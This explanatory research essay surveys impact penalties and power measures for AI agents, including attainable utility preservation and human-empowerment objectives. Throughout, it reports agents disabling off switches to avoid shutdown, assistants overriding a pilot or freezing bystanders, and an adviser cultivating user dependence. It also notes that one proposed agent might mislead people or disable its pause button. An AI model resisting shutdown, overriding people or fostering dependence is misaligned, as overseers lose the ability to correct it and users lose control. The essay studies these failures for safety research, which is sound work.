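A losses-only penalty can detect an agent that gains power by making some states unreachable. Suppose the agent in the key-card world could not put the card back. Taking it would then make both states without the card unreachable, and the penalty would rise from 0.038 to 0.38. The agent would have the same access to the vault whether or not it could put the card back, so the tenfold increase reflects only that the action can't be undone.

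The penalty is a poor guide to power if the agent can give up what it has gained. Walking from the office to the hall without the card incurs a penalty of 0.069, more than taking the card does, because the hall is further from most other states. Putting the card back in the office also incurs a larger penalty than taking it, 0.054, because the vault and the other states with the card are then a step further away. Similarly, the robot with the bucket incurs very little penalty for bringing water into the room with the electronics, as long as it can carry the water out again.

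A two-sided penalty uses the absolute size of each difference, so gains count as much as losses. Taking the card would then cost 0.092, more than half of it from the three states that are now easier to reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* compares the two kinds of penalty in four grid worlds. Besides Box, these are:

- Sushi, in which the agent can take a dish off a conveyor belt before a person eats it
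- Vase, in which the agent gets a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, and may then put it back to break
- Survival, in which the agent can disable an off switch that would stop it before it reaches its goal

For relative reachability, with an agent that does nothing from the start as the baseline, the undesired behaviour occurred as follows:

| Test | Losses only, γ = 1 | Losses only, γ below 1 | Two-sided |
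|---|---|---|---|
| Box: pushes the box into the corner | no | no | no |
| Sushi: takes the dish away | no | no | no |
| Vase: puts the rescued vase back | no | yes | yes |
| Survival: disables the off switch | yes | yes | no |

No version passes all four tests. A different baseline solves the problem in Vase, but the paper reports no results for that baseline in Survival. The off-switch test bears most directly on power. If the agent does nothing, the episode ends and it can reach no further states. Disabling the switch only adds to the states it can reach, which is probably why a penalty on losses alone didn't discourage it. This result depends on how the test represents shutdown, and it did not appear in another grid world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

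The DeepMind researchers knew about this result but still saw a reason to leave gains out. They wrote that penalising gains can make it harder for an agent to bring about desirable change. In Vase, for example, rescuing the vase keeps more states within reach, so a two-sided penalty counts the rescue as an impact, and the agent can lower its penalty by letting the vase break after all. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, an Alignment Forum summary of the research, repeats the argument. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also counts only losses, to discourage negative effects on the environment.

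This is a good reason if the purpose of the penalty is to prevent damage, as it was for relative reachability. But some losses are harmless. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes relative reachability as protecting access to "desirable states", yet the original formula gives every state the same weight. If an agent made a chemical plant incapable of exploding, the formula would penalise it for each state in which the plant had exploded, because those states could no longer be reached. It would not penalise an agent that gained control of the plant without making any other state unreachable.

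## Attainable utility preservation: penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

In 2018, Turner proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Designers pick a set of goals other than the agent's own, and the agent loses reward when an action either increases or decreases how well it could pursue any of them (its attainable utility).

### Why gains should cost something

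Turner started from the idea that an event has an impact on people when it changes their ability to achieve their goals. AUP counts it as impact when an agent uses up resources or acquires means that serve many goals. Making a single paperclip leaves nearly all of the world's energy for other purposes, while turning the planet into paperclips leaves almost none. Similarly, tuning an algorithm for one job does little for other jobs, but inventing a powerful general-purpose algorithm helps with almost any of them.

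People's abilities are hard to compute, so the method uses the agent's own abilities as a stand-in. On AXRP in 2021, Turner said that a robot's designers know which actions it can take, but that he did not know how to write down the actions available to a person. He also argued that as long as people can correct the robot, preserving what it can do preserves much of what they can do with it. The robot's abilities don't exactly match its owner's, since it might, for example, be able to drink more coffee per minute. Turner's argument also assumes that people stay in control of the robot, which is part of what the penalty is meant to ensure.

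*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gave a more direct reason to count gains, because designers have to be able to stop an agent in order to correct it. If the agent hides in the factory when they are about to shut it down, it destroys nothing, but it is better able to achieve almost every goal than if it had not hidden. A penalty on losses alone would miss this gain, as it did in Survival.

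One of the first readers of the 2018 proposal pointed out a drawback of counting gains. A switch that stops the agent could be a supervisor's control, which the agent should leave alone, or an ordinary obstacle, which it should remove. Removing the switch raises the agent's attainable utilities in the same way in both cases, so the penalty is the same.

### The 2018 formula

Turner's first version uses every goal a computer could score. Each goal is a utility function u, which gives the agent's history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. The penalty for an action a is

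Penalty(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(u)) |Q_u(a) − Q_u(no-op)|,

where Q_u is the best expected score for u that the agent could get over a fixed horizon after that action. The weight 2^(−ℓ(u)) depends on the length ℓ(u) of a program for u, so simple goals count for more. Nobody could compute this sum. It describes an ideal, and in worked examples Turner replaced it with a few equally weighted goals.

The sum also needs a scale, since a penalty of 0.01 means little by itself. Turner imagined a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The penalty for using the device is the impact unit, and the designers give the agent a budget of N units. The agent then judges a plan by

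u′ = u − Σ Penalty / (N × impact unit),

where u is its own goal and the sum runs over the actions in the plan. Since u is at most 1, a plan that goes over budget scores below zero, and the agent does better by waiting.

The agent could try to get around the budget by making the unit larger. Turner therefore sets the penalty for any action expected to do this at 1.01, just enough to rule it out. He also counts past penalties against every plan except pure waiting. Otherwise, an agent that had pressed a risky button several times without success could ignore the earlier penalties and keep pressing it indefinitely.

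In one of his examples, the agent can knock over a bucket of paint or enter a closet through a one-way door. The four auxiliary goals are a painted floor, an unpainted floor, being in the closet and being out of it, each with a weight of one quarter. Spilling the paint rules out the unpainted floor, for a penalty of 1/4. Entering the closet rules out two goals, because the agent can no longer get out or reach the paint, so the penalty is 1/2. Suppose the impact unit is 0.5, the budget is one unit and the agent's own goal is a painted floor. The agent scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for spilling the paint and 0 − 1 = −1 for entering the closet, so it spills the paint and then does nothing more.

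### The off switch

The agent now starts on the left of three squares in a row. A person can shut it off unless it has disabled the switch, and the agent believes there is a 95% chance that the person will try. The three auxiliary goals are to be in the left, middle or right square, each with a weight of one third. An agent that is off scores 0 for all of them.

If the agent does nothing, then in 95% of cases it can't achieve any of the three goals. If it disables the switch, it can achieve whichever one it likes. The penalty for disabling the switch is

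3 × 1/3 × 0.95 × |0 − 1| = 19/20.

With the same unit and budget as before, the penalty for disabling the switch scales to 1.9. Even if the agent's own goal is to reach the right-hand square, success is worth only 1, so disabling the switch would leave it with −0.9 at best. The agent therefore lets the person shut it off.

The agent has no reason to shut itself off either. In the 5% of cases where the person would have left it running, it would lose all three goals, which gives a scaled penalty of 0.1.

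The result doesn't depend on the chance of shutdown being 95%. If the chance is p, disabling the switch raises the agent's expected score for its own goal by at most p, which is less than the scaled penalty of 2p. But with a budget of three units instead of one, the scaled penalty at a 95% chance of shutdown falls to 0.63, and an agent that wants to reach the right-hand square does better by disabling the switch.

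Turner suggested starting with a small budget and raising it slowly, stopping as soon as the agent becomes useful. He acknowledged that nobody would know which new plans an increase allowed until they tried it. There may also be no budget at which the agent is both useful and safe. Another early reader noted that a constant penalty of 1.01 would satisfy nearly all the requirements Turner had listed for an impact measure, because it would keep the agent from doing anything.

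### The formula used in experiments

*Conservative Agency* replaced the infinite set of goals with a short list of auxiliary rewards R₁ to Rₙ. These are reward functions that the agent isn't trying to maximise and that serve only to measure what it could do. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could expect for reward Rᵢ if it took action a and then did its best for Rᵢ. The scale no longer needs a paperclip device. If the auxiliary rewards are positive, it can be the total the agent could attain after doing nothing:

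SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op).

At each step the agent then receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is the reward for its task and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty.

In the key-card world, suppose there is one auxiliary reward, a single payment of 1 for reaching the vault. The experiments attach auxiliary rewards to states, so the payment comes once the agent is in the vault, and every step on the way there discounts it. (This is one factor of γ more than in the earlier value calculations.) If the agent is in the office and takes the card now, it can be in the vault in three steps. If it waits first, it needs four. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for taking the card before scaling is

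0.9³ − 0.9⁴ = 0.073.

Hanging the card up again has the same penalty as taking it, because it puts the vault one step further away. Walking from the office to the hall without the card has a penalty of 0.066, which is nearly as large.

All these penalties go to zero as the discount factor approaches one. At γ = 0.996, the default in the experiments, the penalty for taking the card is 0.004. Scaling doesn't prevent this, because the scaled penalty is (1 − γ)/γ, which falls from 0.11 at γ = 0.9 to 0.004 at γ = 0.996. The scaled penalty would be the same if the auxiliary reward were 1 for every step spent in the vault.

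The penalty is small because an agent that waits can still take the card a step later, so taking it now saves only one step. If the clerk were about to remove the card permanently, waiting would put the vault out of reach, and the penalty for taking the card would rise from 0.073 to 0.729 before scaling. The penalty for an action therefore depends heavily on whether the agent would still have the same opportunity after waiting.

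### Results in five small worlds

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in five grid worlds. Three are close to tests from the last section. Options is the same as Box, Offset is the same as Vase, and Correction has an off switch, like Survival. In Damage, the agent must avoid bumping into a person who paces back and forth. In Interference, it must not stop a pallet on its way to a person.

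In most of the worlds the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. The researchers also kept a performance score, hidden from the agent, that subtracted 2 for the side effect. They drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random for each trial by giving every state a number between 0 and 1. The results were:

| Test | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, losses only | AUP, learned | AUP, planning |
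|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Damage | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Correction | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Offset | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Interference | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

An agent passes Correction if it lets the switch shut it off, even though it then can't finish its task. Relative reachability and losses-only AUP fail because they penalise only losses, and staying on counts as a gain.

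The learned version fails for a different reason. It compares disabling the switch now with waiting only one step, after which the agent can still disable it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent remains on. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ) and waiting one step first is worth γ/(1 − γ), so the difference is 1 however high γ is. At γ = 0.996, comparing immediate disabling with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250.

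The planning version uses a model of the world to simulate the agent acting and then doing nothing until the ninth step. It compares the result with doing nothing throughout. By the ninth step the switch has either shut the agent off or not, so the penalty is large. Simulating ahead would make no difference in the key card example, since the card would still be hanging in the office after nine steps.

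The planning agents had a perfect model of a world with a few dozen states. The researchers expected that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the same baseline as attainable utility preservation and counted gains as well as losses. The results are therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for measuring attainable goals instead of reachable states. The tests covered only one kind of gain in power, avoiding shutdown, because the agents could not accumulate resources or build anything.

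In the experiments, a low discount factor made the penalty mostly discourage moving, much as walking to the hall draws a large penalty in the key-card world. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, so the agent's reward for finishing was 1 − λ. In principle, designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, without needing a hidden score.

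### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in much larger worlds. They used SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells, and a small disturbance can spread a long way. In some tasks the agent earns reward for building patterns of grey cells in marked areas, and in another for removing red cells. Green cells don't affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

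A random number for each state was no longer practical, because there were billions of states. The agent first moved around at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers then trained a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. This reward was not designed to relate to green cells. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do on it. For the rest of its training, the agent pursued its task under the penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

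The comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward, compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Building patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Building patterns, with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |

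A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, credited the paper with the first side-effects penalty to work in such a complicated environment without decreasing reward. That claim holds for three of the tasks, but not for building patterns among more green cells. AUP did best on the easy version of building patterns, the only task on which the researchers had tuned the settings.

An agent with a simpler penalty, for any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in two of the tasks where nothing changes by itself, but it also earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, it usually wandered about and earned nothing.

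The penalty also made the agent stop moving when λ was well above 0.5, and it could miss distant effects. Turner wrote, in comments on a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, that if a robot had a big impact on something a mile away, this would probably not show up in any of its auxiliary values. SafeLife also provides little evidence about power, since its score measures only damage to green cells.

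### Why random goals might be enough

Turner calls it surprising that random rewards work, since they contain no information about the right goal. *Conservative Agency* suggests that the ability to achieve one goal is usually correlated with the ability to achieve others. For example, a destroyed agent can't achieve anything, and a faster one is better able to achieve most goals. Five random rewards were enough in Options, but if abilities were unrelated, the researchers would have expected to need an enormous number before one happened to discourage the side effect.

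A result in the appendix of the SafeLife paper explains part of this. Suppose an agent can reliably get from either of two states to the other within k steps. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities of the two states then differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ).

In the key-card world, the agent can take the card in one step and put it back in one step, so with γ = 0.9, having the card changes any attainable utility by at most 1, out of a possible 10. Whichever rewards the designers draw, only actions that are hard to reverse can incur a large penalty. This makes the method practical, because an agent can push a crate around with little penalty as long as it can push it back. It also means that, as with relative reachability, an agent can gain power with little penalty if it could easily give that power up again.

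The correlation is still a hypothesis, and it is hard to use it to explain why SafeLife agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one. Adding rewards had reduced side effects in the small grid worlds, and the researchers wrote that the change surprised them. A reward taken from a random projection of the image, without the autoencoder, worked well in one task and made little difference in the others. So the choice of auxiliary reward matters, even if the reward doesn't have to describe the right goal.

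On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Turner whether the auxiliary rewards would have to refer to things people care about, such as the temperature of a gas instead of the position of every molecule. Turner replied that they should generally work if they have the same format as the agent's task reward. Using that format brings in some information about what matters to people, because somebody had to choose it.

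Turner said he wrote *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* because in 2019 he had no formal explanation for the correlation. He had already guessed in 2018 that the content of the auxiliary goals might hardly matter for advanced agents, because power is useful for achieving many different goals. If so, the penalty might need only one auxiliary reward, such as a reward for staying switched on or even the agent's own reward. He later distinguished the general idea of penalising changes in power from any particular formula. He expected a paperclip maker that followed the idea correctly to make modest improvements to its production line instead of building many factories or copying itself. He admitted that such a penalty would hold back a well-intentioned agent just as much as a dangerous one.

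### Setting the weight automatically

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a May 2026 paper by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, names three limits of the original method. The method requires computing the best possible return for every auxiliary reward, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Overman and Bayati replace the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between each overseer's score for an action and its score for a cautious fallback.

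The weight λ then adjusts itself during use:

λ(next) = λ + η(loss − α),

where the loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, each violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps therefore cancel out one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of violations ends up no higher than α, even if the situations the agent meets are chosen to be as difficult as possible. The proof assumes that the fallback is always harmless and that somebody observes the loss after every step.

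One test of the method used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games with labels for unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, the player committed violations on 21.5% of steps without the penalty. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. The player's reward was about the same with the 15% target as without the penalty, but about a quarter lower with the 5% target. In a second game, a 10% target cut violations from 30% to 8.2% but also lowered the reward by about a quarter. Violation rates also stayed close to their targets in a test with a coding agent.

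Overman and Bayati also compared their adaptive method with standard AUP in a grid world where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter. In summer, the AUP agent, with λ fixed at 0.2, did more harm than the adaptive agent (88 against 61) and stood still for longer. In winter, it did less harm (19 against 55) but visited about half as many cells. The adaptive agent did slightly more harm over the two runs, so its advantage depends on how much its extra exploration in winter is worth.

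The new method keeps AUP's arithmetic but may not measure the same thing. A Q-value reflects what the agent could do later, while an overseer in MACHIAVELLI judges whether a choice is honest or fair. A gain in power adds to the penalty only if at least one overseer considers what the action would enable the agent to do later. The guarantee also applies to a long-run average, which the paper acknowledges makes it less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

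### Turner's later doubts

By 2021, Turner had become less hopeful about using AUP to keep a very capable system safe. On the AXRP podcast, he argued that even if designers could reliably limit how much impact a system may have, competing firms would each have a reason to raise the limit a little further, and eventually one would raise it too far. He still saw more modest uses, such as keeping a robot from breaking things.

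He has since added a notice to his 2018 proposal saying that it was a misconception to treat a reward function as a specification of the agent's goal. He now thinks reward strengthens or weakens patterns in a network during training, and the trained network need not end up pursuing reward at all. On this view, subtracting a penalty from the reward would change what the network learns, but wouldn't ensure that it takes its own power into account when it acts.

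The off-switch calculation is vulnerable to this objection because it describes an agent that maximises the penalised score exactly. The SafeLife results are less vulnerable because they record what trained networks did. But the main comparisons tested those networks in the environments where they had trained, so they don't show whether the networks would also be cautious in new ones.

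## Measuring the options of people instead of the agent's

Attainable utility preservation uses the agent's abilities to stand in for people's, but some researchers have tried to measure people's options directly. Suppose the clerk in the key-card world is in the hall, can sense only which room she is in, and has four steps. While the card hangs in the office, she can finish in any of the three rooms, so her empowerment is 1.58 bits. If the agent has taken the card and keeps it, she can finish in only two, so her empowerment falls to 1 bit, a loss that the agent's own empowerment did not reflect.

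An agent that tries to preserve the clerk's options needs no separate limit on its own power. It can hold any number of cards, as long as she can still get into the vault. This is an advantage because a useful agent may need a lot of power, but it makes people's safety depend on how well the agent measures their options.

### From Asimov's laws to assistants

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics require his fictional robots to avoid harming humans, obey them and protect themselves, in that order of priority. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes using empowerment to get similar behaviour without verbal rules. The robot preserves itself, protects its human partner and responds to what the partner does. It protects the partner by keeping the partner's empowerment high, since an injured or trapped person can do less. The robot doesn't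 need to understand language or human conventions for this. The paper demonstrates the idea only in small proof-of-principle scenarios. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Salge presented the approach as a bottom-up alternative to defining ethical rules for machines.

Later researchers needed something easier to compute than channel capacity. Du and co-authors (2020) measured how widely the final states vary when the person acts at random, according to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025). Myers and co-authors (2024) trained neural networks to approximate capacity from learned representations of states. In both cases the assistant could help without knowing the person's goal. Ellis and co-authors (2025) trained language models to empower their users.

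Du and co-authors also found a problem when their assistant helped people land a simulated spacecraft. If they weighted the pilot's empowerment too heavily, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can move to more places than one on the ground.

### Is empowerment a good stand-in for what people value?

Jacob Cannell defended human empowerment as an objective for very capable AI in a forum essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He argues that nearly everyone wants more health, wealth and future options, whatever else they want, so an AI that doesn't know a person's values can still serve them by increasing what that person will be able to do. Cannell claims that over a long enough period, optimising for people's empowerment amounts to optimising for their values. The "almost" in the title refers to the short term, when people use up options on things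 they enjoy. To account for this, he would have the AI learn what they like.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake, even if evolution gave them those desires because such desires led to power. An AI that optimized only for empowerment would have people accumulate resources and never spend them. He thought whether the distant future is worth having depends on the values furthest from empowerment. He also asked how the formula would distinguish giving someone money from brainwashing them to want more power, if both left them with more resources.

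Cannell accepted the tension over spending and suggested giving the near future more weight. He answered the brainwashing case by predicting that an AI more capable than people would find it easier to create wealth for them than to turn them into better earners. This prediction gives no reason for the measure to count changes to a person's wishes as a loss, so the objection still applies whenever changing the person is easier.

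### When helping one person costs another

An assistant that correctly measures its user's options may still reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, built a set of grid worlds called Disempower-Grid to find out how often this happens. Each world is a 5 × 5 grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each plan a path to a goal square, earn a reward of 1 on arrival, and then get a new goal elsewhere. Boxes can block either of them.

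The researchers trained the assistant in two ways. One version maximises the user's effective empowerment, and the other infers the user's goal and helps with that. Neither takes the bystander into account. To measure the harm, Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, discounting later steps, and subtract this total from the total when the assistant moves at random:

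D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant),

where J is the discounted total. If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The comparison separates the assistant's contribution from the difficulty of the layout. It can also detect a loss that reachability misses, when a state remains accessible but the bystander's own actions no longer determine whether they get there.

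In 100 random layouts for each type of assistant, the bystander lost empowerment this often:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of training differ significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and removes it by freezing the bystander. The other assistant's calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it gains little from freezing them. A detail of how the assistant modelled other people may therefore account for much of the gap between 27% and 96%.

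In the layouts with the largest losses, assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and freeing the bystander wouldn't have helped the user. A penalty on the assistant's side effects might miss the second case, since the bystander was trapped before the assistant acted.

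The percentages count any D above zero, however small, so they don't show how much bystanders lost. The program that generates the layouts also starts the user boxed in, which gives the assistant an unusual amount of rearranging to do. The estimate is simpler than the definition. It takes each possible first move for the bystander, has everyone (including the assistant) act at random for the remaining two steps, and measures how much the first move affects where the bystander ends up. The assistant's training therefore affects the estimate only through the situations it has already created, not through how it would respond to the bystander's next move.

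An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. Yang and colleagues chose to weight the two people equally, and they know of no fact that would settle whose options should count for more.

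### A measure of human power based on goals

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham tackle the weighting problem, and also replace channel capacity with a measure of how well people can achieve goals, since the two can come apart. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the version for whole populations. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to be in. For each goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person reaches it, discounted for delay. It is 1 if they are already there. A person's power in bits is

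I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have, so the agent never has to guess the actual one. The parameter ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters, and they recommend ζ = 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, can reach each result with probability ½ and has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Empowerment would be 1 bit in both cases.

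Most of these formulas were design choices in the 2025 paper, but the 2026 paper derives many of them from axioms. One axiom is that adding a goal a person can't reach should not change their power. Another is that making every goal equally harder to reach should not change which of two situations gives the person more power. Only a logarithm of summed powers satisfies these axioms and a few further conditions.

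Power across a population is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

with one term for each person. The larger ξ (xi) is, the more the total depends on whoever has least. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the agent takes away the first person's only choice, that person's term alone becomes 1, so no gain for the second can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham relate this to the idea of minimal individual rights.

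This protection weakens as the population grows. With three people at 1 bit each, the agent could score higher by taking away one person's last choice if it gave each of the others five options instead of two. The 2026 paper proves that the guarantee holds against gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 other people. In a city of a million, ξ would have to be about 20, and the agent would then give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful. Two more parameters make the agent prefer power that is steady over time and doesn't depend on luck.

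### What the agent would do

The agent chooses actions that increase long-term human power more often than those that don't, but it doesn't always pick the highest-scoring one. This is meant to limit the damage if the measure leaves something out. Heitzig and Potham worked out the consequences in small models.

The agent therefore limits the number of options it offers. If a person is e^β times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others, the best number of options under this measure is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2 this gives 19, whereas an agent maximising empowerment would offer as many as it could. But with 19 options the person gets the one they wanted only 53% of the time, and a user might prefer less variety and fewer mistakes.

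The agent also asks for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and discounts by 0.99 per step, obeying at once gives them a discounted success rate of 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises the rate to 0.96, but asking twice brings it slightly below that because of the delay and the extra chances for error. The agent commits in advance to how it will respond to commands, so that people can plan around it. It usually divides resources equally and follows social norms that help people achieve their goals.

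Other behaviour is less reassuring. The agent might mislead people about what others will do, if false beliefs helped them coordinate. It might do research that only it could understand and so gain more power than the people it serves. It also has a reason to protect itself. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power while the agent is running and 90 while it is paused. The agent leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven, and it tolerates less pausing if it believes it is more useful. It disables a button that would destroy it unless it thinks the person is very unlikely to use it. Attainable utility preservation would penalise disabling a switch, but here doing so can be part of the objective.

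The experimental evidence is limited. In a small grid world, a robot had to fetch a key, unlock a door and move aside so that one person could pass. It learned to do so in all five training runs, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. The experiment included only one person, so it did not test fairness between people, and it had no pause button.

### Losing control to an adviser

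A person may also lose control without anyone blocking a path. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models an AI that can only talk. A fraction ε of the person's behaviour follows its advice, and the rest is what they would have done anyway. Each message changes that fraction:

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message encourages reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. A plain answer has η = 0, while flattery might have more. The person's power is what they can still guarantee whatever the adviser says.

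In the paper's numerical example, the adviser maximises the user's approval, and reliance doesn't fade. A message that builds dependence is less helpful, which lowers approval by 0.1 points, but it raises ε from 0 to 0.01. From then on, the user is slightly less critical and gives 0.01 points more each round. With γ = 0.95, the extra approval adds up to 0.097 over 14 later rounds and 0.102 over 15, so the approval-maximising adviser encourages reliance in a 16-round session but never in a 15-round one. If the relationship has no end, the adviser sends 64 such messages, until the user follows its advice about 47% of the time. A user who would always have chosen a hard but worthwhile task can then guarantee doing it in only 53% of rounds.

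A check at launch doesn't catch this, because no single message does more than the current level of reliance allows. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose from that point on, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its reason to encourage dependence. Neither undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments, and the person in its model either obeys or ignores advice but never uses it to form a better plan. The modeled adviser also seeks approval rather than human power, so the paper doesn't show Heitzig and Potham's agent going wrong.

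### When a powerful agent is acceptable

Suppose the agent keeps the card but lets the clerk into the vault whenever she asks, so she can get there in one step. Her possible goals are the three rooms, with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2. Her power in Heitzig and Potham's measure is then 1.39 bits. It is 1.16 bits if the card hangs in the office instead, because fetching it and returning takes time, and 0.86 bits if the agent keeps the card and refuses to let her in.

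Heitzig and Potham calculate people's power under the policy the agent will actually follow, so an agent that expects to keep opening the door counts 1.39 bits for the clerk and has a reason to keep the card. The advice-channel paper counts only what a person can secure whatever the AI does, which would be 0.86 bits for the clerk. It cites the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that someone who depends on another's goodwill is not free even if the goodwill never fails. The stricter figure is better for judging safety, because the difference between the two is what the clerk loses if the agent's goals turn out to be wrong. By that standard, a powerful agent is acceptable if people would keep their options without its cooperation. If the office had a second card that the agent could not take, the clerk would have at least 1.16 bits even if the agent refused to open the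 door, and the agent's own card would do her no harm.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a partial remedy in which the agent assumes a small chance that it will break down or start working against human power. This gives it a reason not to let people become too dependent on it. The size of the effect depends on the probability the designers choose.

The agent also needs a model of how people behave when pursuing a given goal. The 2025 version assumes that people act partly from habit and partly by imperfect calculation, and that they expect the worst outcome the agent has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of people, and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

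In the option menu example, suppose the agent believes that β = 3 and offers 19 options, but the person's true β is 1. The person then gets what they want only 13% of the time, and their power is −1.6 bits, which is worse than having one certain outcome and no choice. The agent still calculates their power as 2.4 bits. If it makes the same mistake about how much people need its help, it may disable the pause button that would let them correct it.

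## Does control over outcomes amount to the ability to achieve goals?

Heitzig and Potham score people by the goals they could reach, while empowerment counts the outcomes they could bring about, whether or not anyone would want them. Designers face the same choice between goals and outcomes when they measure an agent that might gain too much power. In his thesis, Turner chose goals. He proposed a measure called POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, and wrote that it "seems better" than empowerment.

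*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which introduced POWER, similarly claims that this measure matches intuition in situations where empowerment does not. The two definitions alone show where the measures differ.

### Averaging over goals

POWER treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each goal is a reward function R, and V*(s) is the best return the agent could get for R from state s. POWER averages this over a chosen distribution of reward functions:

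POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't influence the reward for its current state. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

In the key-card world, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in one goal state, and all five states are equally likely to be the goal. A goal N steps away contributes γ^(N−1) to the average, and the current state contributes 1. With γ = 0.9, taking the card in the office raises POWER from 0.942 to 0.96. POWER ranks the five states in the same order as two-step empowerment does.

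This agreement depends on the distribution of goals. If the vault is the goal half the time and the other states are equally likely the rest of the time, POWER is highest in the hall with the card, at 0.964. If the only possible goal is to stand in the hall without the card, taking the card lowers POWER from 1 to 0.9.

The definitions differ in these respects:

| | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
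| Goals | none | a distribution over reward functions |
| Time | counts outcomes up to a fixed horizon | counts every later step, with less weight on distant ones |
| Chance | lowers the score if it makes the effects of different actions hard to tell apart | lowers the score if it keeps the agent from getting what it wants |
| Unit | bits | average reward |

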